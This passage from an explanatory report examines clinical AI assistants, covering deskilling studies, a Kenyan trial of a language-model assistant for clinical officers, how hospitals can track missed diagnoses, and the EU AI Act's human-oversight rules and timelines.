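The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites a third study as reassuring because detection without AI held steady. But that study lasted three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that practice alone could have improved the doctors' skills in that time.

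In practice, the emergency department should have physicians handle a few cases without the assistant at regular intervals, either in the simulator or on days when the assistant is off. These cases should test the checks on the hospital's list, since spotting growths on a screen is very different from questioning a diagnosis. The results will be informative only for the department as a whole, because detecting a fall like the Polish one takes about 820 examinations in each period, far more than one physician could provide.

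### Whether patients do better

Finding more disease does not necessarily improve health. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) notes that a guideline that year made no recommendation on AI-assisted colonoscopy because the evidence about its effect on cancer cases and deaths was very uncertain.

The Kenyan trial found a similar gap with a language model. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the assistant. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and treatment plans improved about as much.

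Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the comparison group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to higher-level care and a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic had 24 patients in the comparison group and 329 in the assistant group.

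The assistant may still have prevented some failures. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and their estimate allows for anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many patients had minor infections and would have recovered whichever diagnosis they were given. The assistant may have improved the notes more than the care, since officers could copy its text into the record that the experts then judged. The trial found no clear change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

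A single hospital will learn even less from its outcome figures. At the Swedish rates, an emergency department with 60,000 visits a year would see about nine acute aortic syndromes and initially miss one or two. It would need many years of data to tell whether an assistant had changed the number missed. The hospital should instead investigate every missed case and near miss, including those that other departments diagnose later, and tell the physician what happened. To do so, it has to store the exact text the assistant showed, the version of the assistant that produced it and the time the physician opened it.

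### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, which apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act requires a second person to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to have a nurse or second physician check the assistant's diagnosis.

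Systems become high-risk by two main routes, with different start dates. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed both, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains:

- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to systems for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. In the Act as adopted in 2024, essential services include sorting emergency calls, dispatching crews and triaging emergency patients.
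- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that this date covers the products in section A of the Act's Annex I, and mentions a grace period for some existing systems.

An assistant sold for diagnosing chest pain would probably count as a medical device and come under the later date. If it also decides which emergency patients to see first, the earlier date could apply. The treatment of a control-room assistant may depend on whether it is a "safety component". The amendment clarifies that a system that only assists users is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. This would hardly exempt an assistant whose mistake could lead an operator to ignore a dangerous fault.

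Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since physicians trained in AI still followed planted errors. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and the setting of use cause the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. A supplier could try to meet that duty with an on-screen warning. A hospital that wants evidence that its physicians can catch the assistant's errors will have to write the planted-error test into the purchase contract.
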